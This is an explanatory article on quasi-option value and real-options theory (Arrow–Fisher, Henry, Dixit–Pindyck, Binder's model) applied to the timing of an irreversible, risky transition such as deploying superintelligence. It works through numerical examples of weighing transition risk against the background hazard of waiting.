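# Quasi-option value and the timing of an irreversible, risky transition

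## The choice of when to make a transition that cannot be undone

In economics and decision theory, the timing of an irreversible transition is the problem of choosing when to take a step that cannot be undone and may end in catastrophe. The best time is rarely obvious because waiting, though it seems cautious, often leaves people exposed to other dangers. Economists worked out much of the theory between the 1970s and the 1990s, while studying decisions to develop wilderness or to build factories whose cost a firm could not recover. More recently, people who study existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something equally final) have asked the same question about superintelligence, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes as AI "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

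In the simplest version of the problem, a single decision-maker chooses each year whether to make the transition, called *crossing*, or wait. A decision-maker who waits can still cross the next year, but one who crosses has no more choices to make. The *transition risk* is the probability that crossing at a given moment causes a catastrophe. The *background hazard* is the probability per year of a catastrophe from any other cause before the decision-maker crosses.

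Superintelligence fits this picture with some idealisation. A superintelligent system that did what people wanted could help defend them against engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and one that did not might kill everybody. A real transition might well consist of many small acts, but the theory requires only that there be some point after which it cannot be undone.

### State risk and step risk

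In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the two kinds of risk weighed in this choice. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* renamed step risk "transition risk", the term used from here on.

An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could hit. Ord remarked in an interview with Fitch that humans have lived with this risk for their whole two hundred thousand years. With a constant background hazard of *d* per year, the chance of getting through *t* years is exp(−*dt*). A hazard of 0.1% a year therefore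 comes to about 9.5% over a century.

Building superintelligence is the clearest example of a step risk. The danger begins when the transition starts, and it never arises if the transition is never made. According to the EA Forum entry, a step risk creates no presumption for or against delay. That seems right, though the choice then depends on the details of the case, since delay helps with a step risk only if something changes before the step.

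State risks are a reason to make the transition sooner, but only to the extent that the transition would end or reduce them. If an asteroid would be just as likely to kill everyone after the transition as before it, the asteroid is no reason to hurry. So anyone who cites pandemics or nuclear war as grounds for building superintelligence quickly is also assuming that a well-behaved superintelligence would eliminate or greatly reduce those dangers.

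### Safety progress and learning

Suppose a laboratory estimates the transition risk at 20%, and after a year of work estimates it at 10%. What explains the lower estimate?

A laboratory's estimate of the transition risk can fall over a year for two reasons. Its engineers may have found and fixed flaws, which lowered the risk itself from 20% to 10%. This is *safety progress*. Or they may have fixed nothing but run many tests, which went better than they had feared. The system is then exactly as dangerous as it was a year ago, but the laboratory has a better idea of how dangerous that is. This is *learning*, a change in what people believe about the risk.

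Safety progress and good news can leave a laboratory with the same risk estimate at the end of the year, but it can plan only on safety progress, because competent repair work should bring the risk down. Suppose its current estimate of 20% is an average over two possibilities it thinks equally likely: the problem is easy and the risk is 1%, or it is hard and the risk is 39%. A perfect test will move the estimate to 1% or 39%, but the average over the two results is still 20%. If the laboratory expected the test to lower its estimate on average, it should have lowered the estimate already.

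Learning does not change, on average, the chance that a transition succeeds if it will go ahead regardless of what is learned. Learning has value only if the decision-maker would act differently after bad news than after good news.

In practice, the same work often both improves the estimate of a risk and reduces the risk itself. A test reveals a flaw, which raises the estimate, and repairing the flaw then lowers the risk. The distinction is still worth keeping because either can happen without the other. For example, a field could get steadily better at measuring a danger that it has no idea how to reduce.

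### A model with safety progress and no learning

In 2021 Binder published a small model of when to deploy a superintelligent system. It is a good starting point because it includes a background hazard and safety progress but no learning. The decision-maker's only goal is to maximise the chance of coming through the transition safely. In the model, a successful transition permanently ends all danger, while a failed one kills everyone.

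Let *q*₀ be the transition risk today, and let it fall at a steady proportional rate *s*, so that after *t* years it is *q*₀ exp(−*st*). To succeed by crossing at time *t*, people must first survive until *t* and then cross safely. The chance of doing both is

exp(−*dt*) × (1 − *q*₀ exp(−*st*)).

As *t* grows, the first factor shrinks and the second rises. To find the best moment, think about waiting a little longer when the transition risk currently stands at *q*. The extra wait lowers the transition risk at the rate *sq*. It also exposes people to the background hazard *d*, and what they stand to lose if that hazard strikes is a crossing that would have worked with probability 1 − *q*. Waiting is therefore worth it as long as *sq* is larger than *d*(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

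*q* = *d* / (*d* + *s*).

Cross once the transition risk has fallen to that level, and wait if it is higher. (Differentiating the formula for success gives the same answer. Since *q* only ever falls in this model, there is one peak and no second chance of a better one later.)

Binder applies the rule to a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, which gives a threshold of 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. The starting risk *q*₀ affects only the length of the wait, not the threshold. From a starting risk of 20%, the transition risk takes about thirty years to fall to 1%. Crossing immediately would succeed 80% of the time, while waiting thirty years and then crossing would succeed about 96% of the time. Roughly three of the four percentage points of remaining failure come from the background hazard during the wait.

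The threshold depends on *d* and *s* only through their ratio. The acceptable transition risk rises to about 9% if the background hazard is ten times larger, at 1% a year, or if safety progress is instead ten times slower, also at 1% a year. With no safety progress, the threshold is 100%, and the decision-maker should make the transition today however dangerous it is, because waiting adds risk and improves nothing. The threshold falls to zero if there is no background hazard, and waiting longer is then always better. If the background hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, the decision-maker should make the transition eventually, since never making it means certain catastrophe.

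Binder was surprised at how easily the model could justify accepting a few percent risk of human extinction. An actor who cares mainly about its own survival has a larger *d* and will accept more risk. The surprise is reasonable, and so is some doubt about the inputs, because nobody has measured *s* for superintelligence and there is no particular reason for the risk to fall by the same proportion every year. If progress stalls and later resumes, following the threshold rule can lead an actor to make the transition during the stall when waiting longer would have been better. The model also assigns no value to a good outcome arriving sooner, and Binder sets aside outcomes worse than extinction.

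The most important omission here is learning. Binder's decision-maker knows *q*₀ and *s* from the start, so they can work out the best date on the first day, and nothing that happens afterwards, except the catastrophe itself, would give them a reason to change it.

In the model, the laboratory from earlier cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 39%. If it expects to learn nothing more, it should use the average of 20% and wait thirty years. If it could learn the risk today, it would cross within about five weeks at a risk of 1% and wait nearly thirty-seven years at 39%. This information alone would raise its overall chance of success from 96.1% to 97.2%. Learning *s* could matter even more, because a decision-maker who discovers that safety work is going ten times slower than planned has to revise the acceptable risk as well as the date.

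In practice, most evidence arrives over years rather than on the first day. The background hazard continues during that time, so the decision-maker has to judge whether the next batch of evidence is worth waiting for.

### How economists came to the missing piece

The economic theory of waiting for evidence began when Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a tract of wild land now or wait, when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state. They started from a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that empirical studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probabilities as certain. The standard method replaced the unknown future benefits with their average and compared the totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental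 Economics*, admitted that he had done this himself, as had generations of other cost-benefit analysts. This method ignores that whoever waits will know more by the time they have to choose again. Arrow and Fisher named the missing amount *quasi-option value*, the extra value that expected learning gives to postponement. They added "quasi" to distinguish it from an older "option value" based on people's dislike of risk, since quasi-option value exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

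Claude Henry, a French economist, published much the same idea in the same year. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, describes Henry spending the 1970s on both theory for the leading journals and detailed case studies of environmental decisions. Henry used the term *irreversibility effect* for his result that someone who expects better information before a later choice will commit themselves less today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people in a laboratory experiment behaved as Henry predicted. Their finding doesn't show that people are always right to choose this way, and later theorists found exceptions.

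Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed that information arrives with time, whatever anybody does about the land. Hanemann called this "independent learning". The assumption is natural for a forest, but much less natural for a technology that people can study properly only by building some of it.

Bernanke (1980, published in 1983) applied the idea to business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, to help explain why investment fluctuates so much over the business cycle. Most theories of the time accounted for what an investor already knows and what the investor will learn only after investing. Bernanke added what the investor can learn by waiting, at a cost. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel, and no one can tell how long it will last. Firms in an importing country could build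 machinery that uses a lot of energy or machinery that saves it, and either would pay better than leaving their money idle. Investment can still collapse, because firms would rather see whether the cartel survives before they commit to one kind of machine.

Pindyck surveyed this work in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), and Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) gave it its standard form. They treated a chance to invest like a financial option, which is a right to buy something at a set price, now or later. The environmental and financial versions had developed largely separately. Fisher showed that they lead to the same formula in the simplest two-period case, and added that the option to postpone has value in that case only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that without learning "nothing would be gained by postponing".

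Binder's model has no learning in it either, but delay is very valuable there because engineers make the transition safer over time, whereas in Fisher's land problem waiting brings only information. If a transition gets safer while people also learn how safe it is, both reasons for delay apply, and an analysis that includes only one of them will get the date wrong.

Applications to dangerous technology came later and are few. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2000 study by Wesseler, who argued that Europe would gain from postponing genetically modified crops. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* reverses the usual assumption by considering the case where only an irreversible commitment brings new information. For superintelligence, the most prominent recent treatment is by Bostrom (2026), who compares building it to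 risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Judging by what is good for particular people rather than humanity in the abstract, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before using it in full.

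## Quasi-option value: what expected learning adds to waiting

Arrow and Fisher's argument about wild land needs only two periods. In Fisher and Hanemann's version (*Option Value*, 1989), a planner decides in each period whether to develop the land, and at first knows only the first-period benefits. Fisher and Hanemann compare what happens when the planner learns the second-period benefits before the second decision with what happens when the planner learns nothing more.

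A planner who relies on average outcomes acts as if no further evidence were coming. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied this mistake in the planning of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that this mistake leads even risk-neutral planners to make irreversible choices too often.

### A crossing with two periods

The same reasoning applies to a dangerous transition. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0. The decision-maker thinks safety is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, so crossing is worth 95. If it is hard, the risk is 80% and crossing is worth 20. Never crossing is worth 40, perhaps because life without the new technology is decent but remains exposed to other dangers.

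Waiting one period carries a 4% chance of losing everything to the background hazard. A decision-maker who survives the wait learns whether safety is easy or hard. Safety does not improve during the wait in this example, so information is the only benefit of waiting.

| Course | Calculation | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | ½ × 95 + ½ × 20 | 57.5 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0.96 × (½ × 95 + ½ × 40) | 64.8 |
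| Wait, learn nothing, then choose | 0.96 × 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Never cross | 0.96 × 40 | 38.4 |

A decision-maker who waits and learns will cross if safety turns out to be easy and otherwise settle for 40. One who waits and learns nothing still expects crossing to be worth 57.5, which is more than 40, and so crosses. They could have crossed a period earlier and avoided the 4% risk they ran by waiting.

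Someone who thinks the choice is now or never will cross, because crossing now is worth 57.5 and never crossing is worth 38.4. They thereby accept a 42.5% chance of catastrophe. Being able to cross later doesn't change their decision if they expect to learn nothing in the meantime, because crossing later is then worth only 55.2. They should wait only because they can expect new evidence before deciding.

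### The definitions

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives definitions that separate what a decision-maker gains by learning from what they gain by merely being able to act later. Let *B* be the worth of crossing, which is unknown at first. Let *F* be the worth of the fallback, the best course still open once the evidence says not to cross, and let *h* be the chance of losing everything during the wait. E[ ] stands for an average over what the decision-maker now believes. Applied to crossing, Traeger's three values are:

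waiting with learning: *V*ₗ = (1 − *h*) × E[max(*B*, *F*)]

waiting without learning: *V*ₚ = (1 − *h*) × max(E[*B*], *F*)

never crossing: *V*ₙ = (1 − *h*) × *F*

The formulas for waiting with and without learning differ only in the order of two operations. Someone who will learn the truth can make the best choice in each case, so the formula takes the maximum first and averages afterwards. Someone who will not learn it has to make one choice for all cases, so the formula averages first. (Traeger also allows for benefits enjoyed during the first period and discounts later ones. Here there are no first-period benefits, and the chance of surviving the wait does the job of the discount factor.)

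*Quasi-option value* is *V*ₗ − *V*ₚ, the value that learning adds if one waits. In the example it is 64.8 − 55.2 = 9.6. *Simple option value* is *V*ₚ − *V*ₙ, the value of still being able to cross later if one will learn nothing new. In the example it is 55.2 − 38.4 = 16.8.

The ordinary net present value of crossing is its advantage over never crossing, or 57.5 − 38.4 = 19.1. Under conventional cost-benefit analysis, any positive net present value justifies acting. Traeger's corrected rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, and to act now only if the net present value is larger than the total. Here the total is 26.4, so waiting is better by 7.3. The rule is equivalent to comparing the value of crossing now, 57.5, with the value of waiting, 64.8, after subtracting the 38.4 for never crossing from both.

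Simple option value is still useful because it corrects a natural mistake about how much is lost by waiting. Someone who declines to cross today can still cross next period, so even if they learn nothing, they lose only 2.3 (4% of 57.5) rather than the whole 19.1. They gain 9.6 by learning, so the net gain from waiting is again 7.3.

Waiting remains the better choice until the hazard, *h*, reaches about 15%, where (1 − *h*) × 67.5 equals 57.5. Without learning, the break-even hazard would be zero. Whether the hazard stays below 15% depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. A background hazard of 1% a year takes about 16 years to accumulate to 15%, while Binder's 0.1% a year takes about 160. These figures don't include the value of having a good outcome sooner.

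Learning can justify a much more dangerous wait than the one in the crossing example. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, at even odds. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who could see the outcome first would invest only in the good case, which is worth 1.5 on average before any loss from delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay destroys less than a third of that value. The break-even loss is higher here because information increases the value of the choice by half, compared with about a sixth for the crossing.

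### How large it is in practice

Fisher and Hanemann estimated quasi-option value for a real plant, using partly invented numbers. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, so a successful hybrid might spare farmers from replanting every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would pay.

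On average, the future benefits of development came to $3.11 billion and those of preservation to $0.76 billion. The quasi-option value was $0.33 billion, which matters even beside a gap of more than $2 billion because a planner who waits can still develop the land later and collect most of the $3.11 billion. By waiting, they lose only the first-period benefits of development. They should therefore wait unless those benefits exceed the first-period benefits of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

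There are few estimates of quasi-option value from actual policy decisions. OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified keeping more of them. But quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right, for instance by counting the forests' benefits to other countries. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggested that quasi-option value can be large. Corrigan and colleagues asked residents what they would pay for cleaner water at once, when they could instead take another year to learn what it was worth to them. The implied cost of committing early was more than 75% of what people would pay in total. The survey had 158 respondents, and it is better evidence that people dislike committing early than that a careful planner would put the cost so high.

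These cases give little guidance about superintelligence, and the 9.6 in the crossing example comes from invented inputs. The example does show which inputs matter, and the value of the fallback is one of the most important.

### Why it is never negative

Expecting to learn more cannot make waiting worse, at least for someone who gets the information free and uses it sensibly. Even if the news might be bad, they could always ignore it and do what they would have done without it, so having it cannot leave them worse off on average.

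The larger of *B* and *F* is always at least *B* and at least *F*, so its average is at least E[*B*] and at least *F*. Hence E[max(*B*, *F*)] is at least max(E[*B*], *F*), and *V*ₗ is never less than *V*ₚ. Fisher and Hanemann reach the same result through Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of convex functions, which applies because the maximum is convex.

This proof makes no assumption about attitudes to risk. Someone who cares only about the average outcome still gains 9.6 by learning before crossing. A risk-averse decision-maker can apply the same formulas after converting the outcomes into utilities, which changes the size of the quasi-option value but cannot make it negative.

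Simple option value is never negative either, since nobody has to use an option to cross later. Waiting is therefore always at least as good as committing never to cross. The OECD makes this point about forests, arguing that as long as some discovery would favour developing the land, waiting is better than promising to preserve it for ever, because waiting also preserves it for now.

Quasi-option value can still be too small to justify waiting. The economist Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that it could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that he had calculated something else, the *net benefit* of waiting over acting now, which can be negative. With a hazard of 20% in the crossing example, waiting to learn is worth 54 and crossing now is worth 57.5, so the net benefit of waiting is −3.5, although the quasi-option value is 8. Fisher and Hanemann also pointed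 out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that waiting is always better, and had written that an action being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

The quasi-option value can be used as an imaginary tax. A decision-maker who has not noticed that evidence is coming would compare 57.5 for crossing now with 55.2 for crossing later, and cross now. A charge of 9.6 on crossing now would reduce its worth to 47.9, and they would wait, as a better-informed planner would. Economists call this a shadow tax because nobody collects it.

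Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling the tax and the value by different names. They are equal when the choice is all or nothing, but they can differ when a planner may develop part of the land. Crossing in a single act is all or nothing, so the two are equal here. The distinction could matter if the transition is gradual.

The tax is useful only to someone who has left learning out of the analysis. A planner who calculates that waiting is worth 64.8 has already included the benefit of learning, and adding another 9.6 would count it twice. The OECD quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues as saying that anyone who knows how to plan for later information has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. This is true, but the calculation still helps to explain a decision to wait or to find what another analysis has missed.

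### Two quantities it is often confused with

In 1964, Burton Weisbrod introduced what economists first called option value. Graham-Tomasi's later chapter, also called *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), describes it as the value, beyond a good's average benefit, that people place on keeping the good available when they are unsure about future demand or supply. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would then be worth $100 to them. The average benefit is $50. If they dislike risk, they might pay $55 today for guaranteed access, and the extra $5 is Weisbrod's option value.

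The visitor in this example is paying for a kind of insurance and need not learn anything before making a decision. Economists argued for years over whether this option value must be positive, a debate that Reiling and Anderson reviewed in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Cicchetti and Freeman offered a proof that it must be, and Schmalensee challenged them. By 1997, Fisher could report general agreement that it can be positive or negative. Option value is therefore not a dependable reason to keep an option open, whereas quasi-option value always favors waiting, though sometimes only slightly.

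The other quantity, the *value of information*, is much more closely related to quasi-option value. Decision theorists measure it by how much better a person does with information than without it, if they choose the best course in each case. In the crossing example, the best course when information is on the way is to wait, which is worth 64.8. Without information, the best course is to cross now, which is worth 57.5. The value of information is therefore 7.3, while the quasi-option value is 9.6.

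The two values differ because quasi-option value is the value of information *given* that one waits. It compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, even if waiting would be a mistake for someone who expected to learn nothing. At a hazard of 20%, the best choice is to cross now whether or not evidence is coming, so the value of information is zero, but the quasi-option value is still 8.

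Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information and never smaller than it. Quasi-option value is larger if the evidence could change the decision and someone who expected no evidence would do better to act at once than to wait. Hanemann added that some of the results need changing if development can be partial.

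The term quasi-option value has no settled definition, so two analysts who agree about every feature of a decision can still report different values for it. OECD uses the term for the gain from waiting rather than making the best immediate commitment. In the crossing example that gain is 7.3, which is also the value of Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

### When learning is a reason to wait

Expected learning gives a reason to wait only if the act is irreversible, the information arrives before the act, and the information could change the decision. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

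Irreversibility matters because someone who could step back after crossing could also use the evidence. Suppose the decision-maker could cross today, find out that safety is hard, and return to the fallback before any harm was done. Crossing today would then be worth ½ × 95 + ½ × 40 = 67.5, more than the 64.8 for waiting, because they would learn in either case and crossing today would avoid the hazard of waiting.

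Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, use the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as an example of an irreversible choice. The hot water underground could produce electricity. If the United States protects the geysers, Congress can later reverse that decision. If power stations draw off the water, the pressure will eventually fall, Old Faithful will stop erupting, and no later law can restart it. Fisher and Krutilla treat an act as reversible for practical purposes if someone can change its consequences at little cost, as a manufacturer can make up for one oversized production run by cutting the next. By that standard, a laboratory that can switch off a system and lose only some revenue has not yet made an irreversible transition.

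Evidence that arrives only after the crossing, or that never arrives, cannot help anyone decide whether to cross. Being very uncertain is therefore not in itself a reason to wait. In the example, a decision-maker who will never find out whether safety is easy or hard is exactly as uncertain as one who will know next period, yet the first should cross now and the second should wait. (This assumes, as the whole example does, that engineers are making no progress on safety in the meantime.)

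Learning adds value to waiting only if it could change the decision. Suppose that never crossing is worth only 15, with everything else as before. If safety turns out to be easy, the decision-maker crosses and gets 95. If it turns out to be hard, they still cross, because crossing is worth 20 and never crossing is worth 15. The value of waiting with learning is then 0.96 × (½ × 95 + ½ × 20) = 55.2, the same as waiting without learning, so the quasi-option value is zero. The decision-maker should cross now, for 57.5, even though waiting one period would reveal for certain whether safety is easy or hard.

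Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that the prospect of learning will not affect a decision if nobody can find out that it was wrong. In his version of Arrow and Fisher's model, with two possible states of the world, the tax equals the probability that the decision-maker would want to reverse the act, multiplied by the gain from reversing it and discounted for the delay. With the original fallback of 40, that is 0.96 × ½ × (40 − 20), or 9.6. With a fallback of 15, the decision-maker would never want to reverse the act, so the tax is zero.

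As the fallback improves from 20, quasi-option value rises by about half a point for each point of improvement. It peaks at 18 when the fallback is worth 57.5, which is also the average value of crossing, and returns to zero when the fallback is worth 95. Information is therefore most useful when the choice is hardest, because at the extremes the decision-maker already knows what they will do.

Between 20 and about 25, the evidence could change the decision, but waiting is still wrong because learning adds less than the 2.3 lost to the hazard. An imperfect test that is equally reliable in both cases would have to be right more than about 73% of the time before a bad result could persuade the decision-maker not to cross. A less reliable test would add nothing to the value of waiting.

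Learning can be useful however bad life without the technology would be, because the fallback is the best course still open, and that may be to cross later rather than never. In Binder's model never crossing means certain catastrophe, yet the laboratory that could not tell whether its risk was 1% or 39% still gained by finding out, because after bad news it could keep working on safety and cross decades later. Suppose that here never crossing is worth 15, but further work could reduce the risk in the hard case from 80% to 50%, with another 10% chance of losing everything in the meantime. The fallback in the hard case is then worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, and bad news again changes what the decision-maker should do. Anyone who says that people would have to cross whatever the evidence showed must therefore argue that crossing immediately after bad news is better than every alternative, including doing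 more work and crossing later.

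## Dixit and Pindyck's option value and the threshold for acting

A firm that could build a factory is in much the same position as someone who could cross. Its opportunity to build is like a financial *call option*, such as the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The fixed price is the cost of the factory, and building uses up the option.

Pindyck gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth $1,100 on average, which leaves a profit of $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect a profit worth $386 today. Building now gives up that opportunity, so the full cost is $1,186, which is more than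 the factory is worth. But waiting also loses the first year's sale, so the firm should still build at once if the factory costs less than about $642.

### How high a fluctuating value has to be

Real prices do not settle after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest in a project whose value never stops moving. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park. Let *V* be the value of the finished project and *I* the sunk cost of building it. They assume that *V* follows a geometric Brownian motion:

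d*V* = *αV* d*t* + *σV* d*z*

Here *α* is the average growth rate, d*z* is a random shock unrelated to all earlier shocks, and *σ*, the volatility, sets the size of the shocks. The firm always knows the project's current value, but is less certain of its value further in the future.

The firm picks a target *V*\* and invests when *V* first reaches it, for a gain of *V*\* − *I*. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar received at that moment is worth (*V*/*V*\*)ᵇ today, so the option is worth

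(*V*\* − *I*) × (*V*/*V*\*)ᵇ.

A higher target brings a larger gain, but later, and perhaps never. Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe the whole problem as this trade-off. The target that makes the option most valuable is

*V*\* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1),

where *b* is the solution greater than 1 of

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − *r* = 0.

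The interest rate is *r*, and *δ* is the payout rate, the income a firm misses each year by not yet owning the project, as a share of the project's value. (For a firm indifferent to risk, *α* equals *r* − *δ*.)

In Pindyck's standard case, *r* and *δ* are both 4% and *σ* is 20%. The equation reduces to 0.02*b*(*b* − 1) = 0.04, so *b* is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If the project costs 1 and is worth 1.5, investing now would gain 0.5, but the option is worth 0.5625.

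The required multiple is about 1.4 at a volatility of 10% and about 2.8 at 30%. With volatility at 20%, doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers the multiple to about 1.4, because waiting then means forgoing larger payouts.

McDonald and Siegel also allow the value to drop suddenly to zero, as when a rival releases something better before an inventor has launched. A chance *λ* per year of such a loss has the same effect as adding *λ* to the interest rate while leaving the growth rate unchanged. In the standard case, a 1% chance per year lowers the multiple from 2 to 1.86. A background hazard that a successful crossing would end has the same effect, so greater danger while waiting justifies crossing on worse terms.

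### Why one measure gives 7.3 and the other 9.6

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, define their option value as the gain from being able to choose now or later, with learning, over having to choose now or never. Let *C* be the value of crossing now, and let *V*ₗ, *V*ₚ and *V*ₙ again be the values of waiting with learning, waiting without learning and never crossing. Then

Dixit–Pindyck value = max(*C*, *V*ₗ) − max(*C*, *V*ₙ).

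In the crossing example this is 64.8 − 57.5 = 7.3, while the quasi-option value is 9.6.

Fisher had argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005) found a mistake in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They showed that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the quasi-option value plus a *pure postponement value*, *V*ₚ − *C*, which is what someone gains or loses by crossing a period later without having learned anything. In the example, the pure postponement value is 55.2 − 57.5 = −2.3. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 9.6 − 2.3 = 7.3, which is lower than the quasi-option value because it includes the loss from waiting.

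Mensink and Requate's formula applies when waiting to learn is best and someone who had to choose now or never would cross. Traeger gives a relation that holds in every case:

Dixit–Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − [NPV]⁺ − [*V*ₗ − *C*]⁻.

NPV is the net present value of crossing, *C* − *V*ₙ. The bracket with a plus keeps a number only if it is positive, and the bracket with a minus only if it is negative. In the example, the terms are 9.6 + 16.8 − 19.1 − 0 = 7.3. If the hazard of waiting is 20% rather than 4%, they are 8 + 14 − 25.5 + 3.5 = 0. The freedom to wait is then worth nothing, because a sensible decision-maker would not use it.

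Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, explain that the two measures coincide if someone who expected to learn nothing would also hold off, and would gain nothing from being able to cross later. For example, if the fallback is raised from 40 to 60, both measures are 16.8.

If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, it is best to wait. If it is zero, it is best to cross now when the net present value is positive and never to cross otherwise. This always leads to the same choice as the earlier rule, which compares the net present value with the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The earlier rule is easier to get wrong, because someone who forgot the simple option value would compare the net present value of 19.1 with the quasi-option value of 9.6 and cross, even though waiting is better.

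For this reason, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) concludes that quasi-option value has little use in applied work. It is clumsy as a decision rule, but it can separate the value of learning from other reasons to wait, which the Dixit–Pindyck value cannot. Suppose that engineers working during the wait would cut the risk in the hard case from 80% to 70%. The decision-maker would still take the fallback in the hard case, so waiting with learning remains worth 64.8 and the Dixit–Pindyck value remains 7.3. But waiting without learning is now worth 0.96 × 62.5 = 60, so the quasi-option value drops to 4.8. The other 2.5 is the gain from waiting for the engineers' work alone. An analyst could not tell from the 7.3 that this safety progress was now enough reason to wait, even without learning.

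### From a factory to a catastrophe

Economists already apply this theory to AI as an ordinary investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats deploying AI in a company as irreversible because the company cannot recover what it spent on implementing it. A company that deploys too early loses that money but carries on.

The cost of a catastrophic crossing is everything people would have had without it. On a small scale, McDonald and Siegel similarly count the lost value of the Everglades as part of the cost of the canal. For the formula to apply to a crossing, *I* has to be the value of never crossing and *V* the value of crossing.

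On that reading, the standard multiple gives absurd advice. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 100 and never crossing is worth 60. Requiring twice the value of never crossing would mean waiting for a crossing worth 120, so nobody could ever cross, even if they were certain it was safe. The multiple is derived using a geometric Brownian motion, which has no upper limit. A firm holds out for twice its cost partly because the value might go much higher still, but a crossing can never be worth more than one that is sure to succeed, so there is less to gain from waiting as the risk nears zero. The multiple of two therefore can't be used to decide how safe superintelligence should be before anyone builds it. It is still true, as in the standard model, that crossing has to be better than waiting, not just better than never crossing.

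The lack of a market causes a different problem. In the widget example, Pindyck can value the option without knowing how anyone feels about risk. The firm sells 8.5 widgets short, borrowing them to sell now and buying them back next year. If the price rises, its option is worth $850 and it owes $1,275. If the price falls, its option is worth nothing and it owes $425. The firm is down $425 either way, so it bears no risk and the ordinary interest rate applies.

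Nobody can hedge a crossing like this, if only because nobody would be left to collect on an asset that paid out after extinction. Pindyck notes that without a suitable asset there is no theory for choosing the discount rate, and the choice matters a great deal. In the standard case, doubling the interest rate to 8% raises the multiple to about 2.8 if the payout rate is held fixed, but lowers it to about 1.6 if the growth rate is held fixed instead. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also assume well-diversified investors, who can bear a loss on one factory because they own parts of many others, whereas humanity cannot spread its risk over many crossings.

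The two-period comparison doesn't require a market or diversification. Anyone who can assign probabilities and values to the outcomes can make it, but the values then have to reflect how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary loss.

### When more uncertainty shortens the wait

More uncertainty does not always mean a longer wait, even for factories, although the multiple rises with volatility. Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, showed that more uncertainty can make a firm more likely to invest. This is because volatility raises the target but also changes the chance of reaching it, as *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?* also discusses. For a project worth 70% of its cost, with the standard interest and payout rates, the target at a volatility of 5% is about 1.2 times the cost, but the chance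 of reaching it within ten years is below 0.1%. At a volatility of 20%, the target is twice the cost, and the chance is about 5.5%.

A more basic objection is that much of the uncertainty about a crossing differs from uncertainty about a market price. A price keeps fluctuating, so someone who knows today's price exactly is still unsure of next year's. But whether safety is easy or hard is a fixed fact that people don't know, and the closer they get to certainty about it, the less their beliefs can be expected to change.

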